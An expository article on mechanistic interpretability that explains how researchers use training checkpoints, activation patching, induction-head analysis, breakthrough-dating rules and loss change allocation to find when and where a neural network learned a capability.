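# Tracing a capability across training checkpoints to find where in a neural network it was learned

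## What it means to ask where a capability was learned

A neural network acquires its abilities through training, a long series of small automatic adjustments to the numbers that determine its output. A language model starts with random numbers and ends up able to translate a sentence or finish a quotation, but the people who trained it usually cannot tell which part of the network produces such an ability or when in training it developed. However, they save copies of the network during training. Researchers can compare these copies to try to work out when an ability appeared, what changed inside the network at that time, and whether the same parts still produce it at the end of training.

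This research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Most people in that field examine finished models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two uses for training histories. Researchers can try to explain the history itself, or they can use it to settle questions about the model.

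### What training changes

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to move all the parameters a short way towards lower loss. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, one step is

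$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $z$ for the training example or examples in that step, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Someone tracing a capability cares about the loss on examples that call for that capability, and these are generally different from the examples in the step. For a short step, the change in loss on such an example $z'$ is approximately

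$$\mathcal{L}(z',\theta^{t+1})-\mathcal{L}(z',\theta^{t}) \approx \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z',\theta^t)^\top(\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t)$$

The right-hand side adds up each parameter's gradient on $z'$ times the change in that parameter. A parameter can therefore change a lot and contribute almost nothing, because its gradient on $z'$ is close to zero. It can also change in a direction that worsens performance on $z'$ while the step as a whole improves it.

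A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's parameters at one point in training. A researcher can load it and run any experiment that would work on a finished model. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training dynamics of language models, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that chances to look at more than one training run of a large model are rarer still. Much of the work therefore relies on suites released for research, such as Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public body of text.

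### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are almost all transformers, and a transformer has few kinds of part. It turns each token of the input into a vector, and that vector then passes upward through the layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. For layer $\ell$,

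$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities. Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can take one out, or swap in another, and let the rest of the computation run.

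Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to mix the values, transforms the mix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, which matters for the circuit described below. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel.

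The other main part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information and MLP blocks transform it or retrieve facts. "Component" here means any such named part, from a whole layer down to a single neuron.

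### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) teaches the idea with a tiny invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects the completion. Real circuits are messier, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

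Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model loses. In the toy circuit, an experimenter could set the head's output to zero. The neuron would then receive "Peace" without "Nobel" and would no longer boost "Prize". Many researchers prefer to substitute the component's average output over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Ablation is imprecise because a component's output may carry many kinds of information at once. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activations with those from another input or another model, which may be an earlier checkpoint of the same one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the method as three runs. First, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. Next, it processes "The Colosseum is in". Finally,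 it processes the Colosseum sentence again, with one component's activations replaced by those from the Eiffel Tower run. If "Paris" becomes much more probable than in the second run, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model represents the language, and might not affect its recall of the city.

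The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, corrupting the head alone breaks the completion, but restoring the head alone has no effect because the word "Peace" is still missing. Running only the restoring test would therefore miss the head.

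Redundancy can also make a head look much less important than it was. In some models, when an experimenter ablates a head that does an important job, a backup head that had been nearly idle takes over part of that job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

### How an induction circuit works

The most studied circuit in this literature continues repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a passage, B is a good guess for what comes next when A reappears. An induction head is an attention head that implements this guess by attending from the second A to the earlier B and raising B's probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

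Finding B is the hard part, because the residual stream holds information about A at the second A and information about B at B's position. An attention head that compares the two positions has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task needs two attention layers.

A previous-token head in a lower layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the current position. B's position therefore contains information about A, the token before it. In a higher layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the information the previous-token head copied. The query for A matches the key at B's position, so the head attends to B. Its remaining weights copy the token it attends to, which raises the logit for B. Elhage and colleagues call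 this K-composition because the output of one head feeds into the keys of another.

They worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model that had attention heads and no MLP blocks. To check it, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right places. A one-layer model cannot do this, because it can only learn a table of fixed associations of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely".

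In larger models the weights are much harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random sequences. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Induction heads start as ordinary attention heads and develop this behavior during standard training, rather abruptly and early on.

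### Four questions in one

With a concrete circuit to hand, "where was this learned?" turns out to cover four questions, and each needs its own measurement.

- When did the behaviour appear? A test on repeated sequences, run at every checkpoint, gives a date.
- Which parameters moved so as to lower the loss on those sequences? The answer needs gradients as well as the distances that the parameters moved.
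- Which components carried the behaviour at that time? Ablation or patching on a checkpoint from the period can show this.
- Which components carry it now? The same experiments answer this on the final model.

These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ. For example, a behaviour can appear long after the circuit that produces it starts to form. In grokking, a phenomenon in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Barez and colleagues recount how Neel Nanda and others analysed such networks in 2023 and found that the circuit for the general solution grew gradually throughout the plateau in test accuracy. Accuracy rose sharply only once that circuit dominated, so dating the capability by accuracy alone would place it well after most of the circuit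 had formed.

The parameters that change while a capability is learned can also belong to different components from the ones that the capability depends on. Tracking parameter changes shows how training built the capability, while ablation shows which components the trained network uses for it. For example, a previous-token head may have been in place for some time, because knowing the previous word is useful for many things, when a head in the layer above develops into an induction head. The parameters that change during that period belong mostly to the upper head, although the behaviour depends on both. A head can also acquire a new function while its own parameters stay the same, because its output depends on what earlier layers write to the residual stream, and those layers may change.

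A capability can persist through training even as different components, such as attention heads, come to implement it. Researchers who locate a capability in a finished model have answered only the last of the four questions, but many readers will assume they have answered all four.

### Disturbing a finished model and reading its history

The standard way to locate a capability is to disturb a finished model by ablation or patching. The great strength of this method is that it is an experiment. If "Paris" appears when the experimenter overwrites one MLP block but not when they overwrite another, the intervention caused the difference. The result holds for that checkpoint and for prompts like the ones in the test.

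Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, but leaves open whether the formation of the circuit caused the capability to develop during training. Saphra raises a different worry in an interview with Quanta Magazine. Shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French, but perhaps only because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network. In that case, the damage reveals little about the neuron's function.

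Training history also provides evidence about the order in which components and behaviours develop. If a component takes on its role only after a behaviour has appeared, it cannot have first produced that behaviour, however important it looks at the end of training. The evidence for a link is stronger if the structure appears at the same time as the behaviour or just before it. Saphra gives the example of a masked language model (a type trained to fill in hidden words) whose grasp of certain difficult points of grammar improved rapidly right after one kind of internal structure developed.

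Order alone is weak evidence of cause because many things change at once in a training run. Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head can acquire specialised functions within the same window, so a capability that arrived then would appear to coincide with any of them. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, which is a model's improvement at prediction as it receives more context. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models, they rate the evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as medium and correlational.

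The two approaches can be combined by ablating the same head at every checkpoint, which shows how its causal effect changes over training. Intervening in training itself comes closest to testing whether a circuit's formation produced a capability. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that an induction circuit could form within one layer, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop. Repeated runs also help. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many runs that differ only in their random starting point, coincidence is a poor explanation.

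### Why people want the answer, and whether a finished model is enough

One reason to trace a capability through training is to explain why the model works as it does. Saphra distinguishes this from how the model works, and the title of Saphra's essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, names the habit of looking only at a model's final state and ignoring its evolution. Another reason is to intervene during training. If a model is starting to memorise sensitive text, its developers could change the data before the memorisation becomes fixed. Barez and colleagues sketch a procedure in which developers set an acceptable range for some quantity in advance, monitor it at each checkpoint, intervene or roll back if it leaves that range, and then test again. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

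The answer might also guide which parameters to update later and which to freeze. Gradient routing works on a related principle. It restricts which parameters receive updates for chosen concepts, so that the resulting computation sits in a known region that developers can later switch off. It is doubtful that a location found after the fact is equally useful. Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

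Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for studying training in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They describe models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and object to finding a fault in a finished model and training it away. They argue that such repairs are brittle, citing work in which users got round safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They propose to judge understanding by whether it lets people predict a property before a run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that yields the properties they want. Developers can already forecast overall loss from model size and computing budget, but not most other properties.

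Their strongest example concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that these neurons damaged performance, even though they looked like the units a network uses to recognise things. Ranadive and colleagues explained in 2023 that they were left over from early training. This is a good example, but it is mainly evidence against inferring a neuron's function from its activity, and weaker evidence against ablation and patching.

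The opposing view is that studying the finished model is enough. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field is to take a single checkpoint and understand it, even if that takes a great deal of time and effort. One simple argument for this view is that a model's output depends on its parameters and its input, with perhaps some randomness in sampling. Two models with identical parameters will therefore behave identically whatever their histories, so the history contains no information for predicting behaviour that the parameters lack.

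That argument seems right, but it depends on someone being able to read the parameters well enough to use what is in them. Nobody can currently do this for a large model, so training history can still be useful evidence. The argument also covers only predicting how the finished model will behave. A developer who wants the next training run to go differently needs to know how training led to the current parameters, and the parameters don't show which of several possible routes it took. Nanda conceded part of this in the same conversation, saying that training history might be necessary to explain vestigial parts, which were useful early in training and remained after something better replaced them. Nanda knew of no concrete example but expected some to exist.

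Nanda's work on grokking gives some support to each side. Nanda described trying hard to understand the network at the end of training, after which the story of what happened during training "just fell out". The measures of the circuit's growth came from the final network, but the earlier checkpoints were needed to show that the circuit had been forming long before accuracy on new examples rose.

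## Choosing a measure and a set of checkpoints to date the capability

To date a capability, a researcher needs a test that requires it, a scoring rule, and a set of checkpoints. Both the scoring rule and the spacing of the checkpoints can change the estimated date, sometimes by billions of training tokens.

### Accuracy and continuous scores

Accuracy is the obvious score, but it has a built-in threshold, because an answer counts as right only if it beats the alternatives. A continuous score also registers near misses. A common one is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

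Suppose that a test consists of equally hard questions with two possible answers, and that the logit difference grows by 0.5 from each checkpoint to the next:

| Checkpoint | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | 0.22 | −1.50 | 0% |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.32 | −1.14 | 0% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.44 | −0.83 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.58 | 100% |
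| 5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 100% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.78 | −0.25 | 100% |

The log-probability makes more than half of its total gain before accuracy changes. Real questions vary in difficulty, so real accuracy curves climb over several checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a score like accuracy as the probability that a hidden continuous quantity exceeds a threshold, so accuracy appears to jump more sharply when the questions are more alike.

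The lag also appears in practice. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested a small model on repeated random sequences throughout its training. Accuracy improved slightly later than the average rank of the right token. The right token can climb from last place among 50,257 to second without changing accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of scores like these. That explains some cases but not all. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found abrupt improvements in the grammar of BERT, a masked language model, and the jumps remained when they switched to continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same for two broad multiple-choice exams,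 although it plots performance against pretraining loss instead of time. A jump in accuracy is therefore a reason to rescore the test with a continuous score. If the jump remains, the behaviour probably did change quickly.

The wording of the test also matters. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared the probabilities of endings such as "books." and "book." after "I love". They included the full stop because "book" alone could begin a valid longer phrase. In the Pythia models, the probabilities of the correct forms began to rise before 100 million tokens of training, and these forms eventually became about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect ones.

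### Gradual change under a sudden jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured the slow growth of a circuit behind such a jump. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon got those right. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

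They worked out the method from the finished network. It represents numbers as angles, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations, and it scores each candidate answer $c$ with terms of the form

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Each term is a wave that is largest when $c$ is the right answer. A single wave would score some wrong answers almost as highly, but the network adds waves at five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

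Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could filter the logits of every earlier checkpoint. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies, so it measures how well the circuit performs alone. Excluded loss removes them and is computed on the training examples, so it measures how well the network would do on those examples without the circuit.

Until epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss because the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was increasingly using the circuit for answers it had previously memorised. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, removed the rest of the memorised solution. This drop in test loss began about 8,000 epochs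 after the circuit started to form.

This is still the clearest case of its kind, but the method is hard to reuse. Someone has to decode the finished circuit first, which took a lot of manual work even for this tiny network. The measures also track only the frequencies that the finished circuit uses, so a network that temporarily relied on other frequencies would do badly on restricted loss even if it could add. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. Later in 2023, Varma and colleagues made some progress on prediction by treating grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, this account correctly predicted that a network could lose the general solution again if it had too little training data.

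### Reading a date off a curve

Once there is a curve, the researcher needs a rule for turning it into a date. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, define the start of a breakthrough with a formula that Chen and colleagues had applied to BERT:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

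The capability's date is the step $t$ at which the change in the score $f$ over the next $\Delta$ steps most exceeds the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps. This is roughly where $f$ accelerates most.

The score has to rise as the model improves. For a loss, which falls, one should therefore use $f=-L$. Here is an invented series with $\Delta = 100$:

| Step | Loss | Fall over previous 100 steps | Fall over next 100 steps | Difference |
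|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | | 0.1 | |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.7** |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 700 | 1.1 | 0.1 | | |

The breakthrough starts at step 200, although the loss falls fastest between steps 300 and 400. Without the minus sign on the loss, the formula would give step 500, where the drop ends.

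The formula returns a step for any curve, even one with no breakthrough, so the size of the largest difference matters too. The window length also affects the result, because a short window can pick out noise and a long one can merge separate events. Kangaslahti and colleagues used a window of 100 steps for a small model trained on addition. They called a breakthrough hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. They found such breakthroughs with POLCA, which splits up the loss on each example.

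Other rules date different events. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve and use the point where the first two meet, which marks the start of the rise. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, uses the first checkpoint at which a head's attention to the required position is more than 50 times a baseline. By that rule, induction heads appear at 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Xu's previous checkpoint was at 10 billion, so the heads crossed the threshold somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and they may have begun to specialise well before 10 billion.

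### What the public checkpoints allow

Many capabilities appear very early in training, and evenly spaced checkpoints miss most of that period. Log spacing places more checkpoints there by making each step number a constant multiple of the one before. The Pythia suite uses both schemes. Each of the original models has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The first checkpoint after training starts comes after a single step, or about 2.1 million tokens.

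Few other suites start so early. Xu notes that the first published checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. OLMoE's induction heads already pass Xu's threshold at that first checkpoint, so we can tell only that they formed sometime before it.

Among the newer releases, OLMo 2 1B has 267 checkpoints, at least one every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Ai2 also published a separate set from early in that model's training, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens for OLMo 3 7B and about every 210 billion for Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found no OLMo 3 checkpoints from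 the period when grammatical preferences begin to form.

Widely spaced checkpoints are good enough for some questions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart to compare the order in which skills emerge in OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project. Checkpoints that far apart would miss the formation of induction heads in Pythia.

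Some developers now publish checkpoints from post-training as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three such models:

- OLMo 2 7B has checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning.
- Apertus 1.5 8B has checkpoints after each of four stages, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers' report, says that each stage has its own repository.
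- OLMo 3 7B has one line of post-training for explicit reasoning and another for conversation. In a third, reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, which helps to separate its effects from those of fine-tuning.

Ai2 also released checkpoints from within the training stages. Its model card for the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B, which FriendliAI reproduces, includes instructions for loading the checkpoint from step 1,375.

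*Coopshift* (2026) collects base, fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints from seven model families, including SmolLM2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-Cascade. It also notes that the fine-tuned InternLM2 model descends from InternLM2-Base, whereas the separately released InternLM2 had further pretraining. Comparing the fine-tuned model with InternLM2 would mix the effects of that pretraining with those of fine-tuning.

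Boundaries between stages of base-model training need similar care. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides this training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer contexts. A capability that appears at a boundary may have appeared then because the data or the learning rate changed.

### Predicting where to look

Anyone training a model from scratch can choose when to save it, and for induction heads there is a formula that helps. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different batch sizes and context lengths, and added six Pythia models. They then fitted an equation for the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form:

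$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

$B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in a sequence. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across the 35 models, and model size made no significant difference.

For Pythia, with $B=1024$ and $C=2048$, the equation gives about 0.82 billion tokens, or step 390. A model trained on batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens would need only about 46 million tokens but some 2,800 steps. A date in tokens from one training run can therefore be badly wrong for another. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by about 55 per cent but cuts the number of steps by more than a fifth.

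Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 fall on either side of the predicted point, with none between them. Accuracy on repeated sequences should rise at about step 450, according to the constants Aoyama and colleagues fitted to it. That is in the same gap, so the published checkpoints cannot show which came first. Someone repeating the run could save a checkpoint every 20 steps from 200 to 800, and space them more widely before and after. Those 31 checkpoints would allow for the prediction being wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

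The equation is an empirical fit and applies only to induction heads. The six Pythia models also share a single batch size and context length, so they provide only one point at the largest scale. The equation is a good guide to where to put checkpoints, but it does not replace measuring the capability at those checkpoints.

### Why one training run is not enough

A single training run doesn't show how much the date of a capability would vary if the run were repeated. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size. Each new run used a different random seed, which changed both the initial parameters and how the training text was batched.

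The timing was mostly consistent across model sizes and seeds. Scores began to improve at around step 1,000, and most measures of the linguistic information in the models' activations levelled off by about step 10,000. However, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in their loss and sudden drops in performance. A researcher who had only one of those runs could easily mistake this instability for a normal stage of training.

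Runs with similar overall scores also disagreed about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5. The date at which a model first answers a particular question may therefore carry over to another run less reliably than the date at which it masters a kind of task.

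Averaging across training runs can hide differences between them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores small models trained on addition by their highest loss on any token of each correct answer, a continuous counterpart to requiring an exact match. Even on this continuous measure, the runs fall into two groups, so an average could describe a model unlike any of them. It is better to date the capability separately in each run and report the spread.

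### When the answer is readable before the model gives it

Even a good behavioural measure, run on enough checkpoints and seeds, shows only when the model's behaviour changed. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) looked for earlier signs of the capability in a 30-million-parameter model that answers questions by following chains of relations between invented entities. Lam-Muir trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations on questions that the model was still getting wrong.

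When the questions used abstract symbols, the probe was right 10.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for the same procedure on an untrained model. When they used English-like sentences, it was right 5.6 per cent of the time. Guessing among the 40 answers would give 2.5 per cent, but knowing which answers were common would give 4.8 per cent, barely below the probe's result. Some information about the answer was present before the model could give it, though very little for the English-like questions.

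Lam-Muir argues that running the probe at every checkpoint would not work here as a way to track how the information builds up. The probe uses only questions that the model has yet to answer correctly, so questions drop out as the model learns them, and a change in the curve could come from the change in questions instead of from the model. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that covered all 40 answers at least twice, and found none that lasted even two consecutive checkpoints. Including the learned questions would keep the set fixed, but the probe would then be reading answers that the model already gives.

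Even a clean curve would not show whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Lam-Muir concludes that identifying the computation that training produced requires causal intervention, and that behaviour and probes are not enough. The experiment covers one small model in an artificial world, so it provides little evidence about how often answers are readable early in large language models. But the shrinking set of questions would be a problem for any study that selects its examples the same way.

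## Attributing the fall in loss to individual parameters

Once a researcher knows roughly when a network learned a capability, the next step is to find which parameters moved to produce it. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced loss change allocation (LCA), which divides every change in a network's training loss among the parameters that moved. It multiplies each parameter's movement by the slope of the loss in that direction, because a parameter can move a long way without affecting the capability.

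### Splitting the loss along the training path

Training takes the parameters along a path $C$ from their starting values $\theta^0$ to their final values $\theta^T$. The change in loss between the two ends equals the integral of the gradient along that path:

$$L(\theta^T)-L(\theta^0)=\int_C \nabla_\theta L(\theta)\cdot d\theta$$

The dot product is a sum with one term for each parameter, so the integral splits up in the same way:

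$$L(\theta^T)-L(\theta^0)=\sum_i\int_C \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,d\theta_i$$

LCA assigns the $i$-th integral to parameter $i$. For a single short step $t$, this is roughly the parameter's gradient times its movement:

$$A_{t,i}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta^t)\,\big(\theta_i^{t+1}-\theta_i^t\big)$$

A negative value means that the parameter helped, because its movement lowered the loss. A positive value means that it hurt.

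Training can move parameters in a harmful direction for several reasons. The optimiser chooses each step using a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data, whereas Lan and colleagues measure the loss on the whole training set. A step that lowers the loss on the minibatch may raise it on the rest of the data. Many optimisers also use momentum, which combines the current gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones, so a parameter can keep moving in the same direction for a while after its gradient has changed sign. Finally, a step may be too long, carrying a parameter past the bottom of a valley in the loss and up the other side.

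Because the shares add up to the total change in loss, a researcher can group them in any way. Summing one parameter's shares over all steps gives its contribution to the change in loss over the whole run. Summing the shares of all the weights in a neuron or layer gives a loss curve for that component alone.

Other measures of a parameter's importance lack this connection to the loss. Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to each parameter, depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In some networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged but changes the Fisher information of both layers. Fisher information is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a parameter's movement lowered or raised the loss.

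### Correcting for curvature

The formula for a single step uses the gradient at the start of the step, but the gradient changes along the way. Consider a loss with two parameters,

$$L=\tfrac12\theta_1^2+2\theta_2^2$$

and a step from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.5). The loss falls from 2.5 to 0.82, a change of −1.68. The gradient is $(\theta_1, 4\theta_2)$, or (1, 4) at the start, so the first-order estimate is $1\times(-0.2)+4\times(-0.5)=-2.2$. This overstates the fall because both slopes became shallower as the parameters approached zero.

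Lan and colleagues correct for this with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for approximating integrals. They replace the starting gradient with a weighted average of the gradients at the start, the midpoint and the end of the step:

$$\tfrac16\Big[\nabla L(\theta^t)+4\,\nabla L\big(\tfrac{\theta^t+\theta^{t+1}}{2}\big)+\nabla L(\theta^{t+1})\Big]$$

For the step above, the calculation is as follows:

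| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | −0.2 | −0.5 | |
| Gradient at start | 1 | 4 | |
| Gradient at midpoint | 0.9 | 3 | |
| Gradient at end | 0.8 | 2 | |
| Weighted average gradient | 0.9 | 3 | |
| First-order share | −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Corrected share | −0.18 | −1.5 | −1.68 |

The corrected shares add up to the true change. Simpson's rule is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the step. In a real network it is an approximation, so Lan and colleagues kept halving the interval until the error at each step was below 0.001. The gradient at the end of one step is also the gradient at the start of the next, so adding the midpoint only doubles the number of gradient calculations.

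The correction becomes essential when a parameter crosses a valley. Suppose that $\theta_2$ had moved from 1 to −1. Its part of the loss would be the same before and after, and Simpson's rule gives zero, but the first-order estimate gives a fall of 8. Over thousands of steps, such errors accumulate. Lan and colleagues compared the total change in loss that each method implied with the actual change. Here are some of their results, where a negative error means that the method overstated the fall:

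| Network, data and optimiser | First-order error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD without momentum | −4,250% | −0.27% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | −75% | 0.004% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum | −1,190% | 0.03% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum | −1,372% | 0.14% |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is an optimiser that also rescales each parameter's step. For ResNet-20, the first-order shares add up to nearly 13 times the real fall in loss. None of the nine combinations tested had a first-order error below 75 per cent.

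### What the method showed in image classifiers

Lan and colleagues applied the corrected method to small networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On an average step, only 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters with a non-zero share helped to lower the loss. The figure was close to half in every layer, and it rose only slightly in early training, when the loss was falling fastest.

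No single group of parameters accounted for most of the fall in loss throughout training. Individual parameters alternated between lowering and raising the loss, and most lowered it on about half of the steps. In ResNet-20, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. Plots of single weights show them swinging back and forth across a shifting valley, lowering the loss on the way down and raising it when momentum carries them up the other side. The network's progress is therefore the small net result of much larger contributions that mostly cancel out. For someone tracing a capability, LCA from a single step is close to useless, and even totals over many steps need to be checked against repeated runs.

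The totals for whole layers were more consistent. In ten runs of ResNet-20 with SGD, every layer reduced the loss overall except the first and the last, which increased it. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values made no difference to the final loss, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. Freezing the last layer in the same way improved training. The neighbouring layers also reduced the loss by less, but the increase avoided by freezing was larger than this shortfall.

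A layer with a positive total can still be worth training. In AllCNN, another image classifier, the last layer also hurt overall with SGD, but freezing it made the final loss worse. LCA describes a run in which all the layers were changing and responding to one another. Freezing one layer changes the path the others take, so the totals from the original run cannot predict the final loss.

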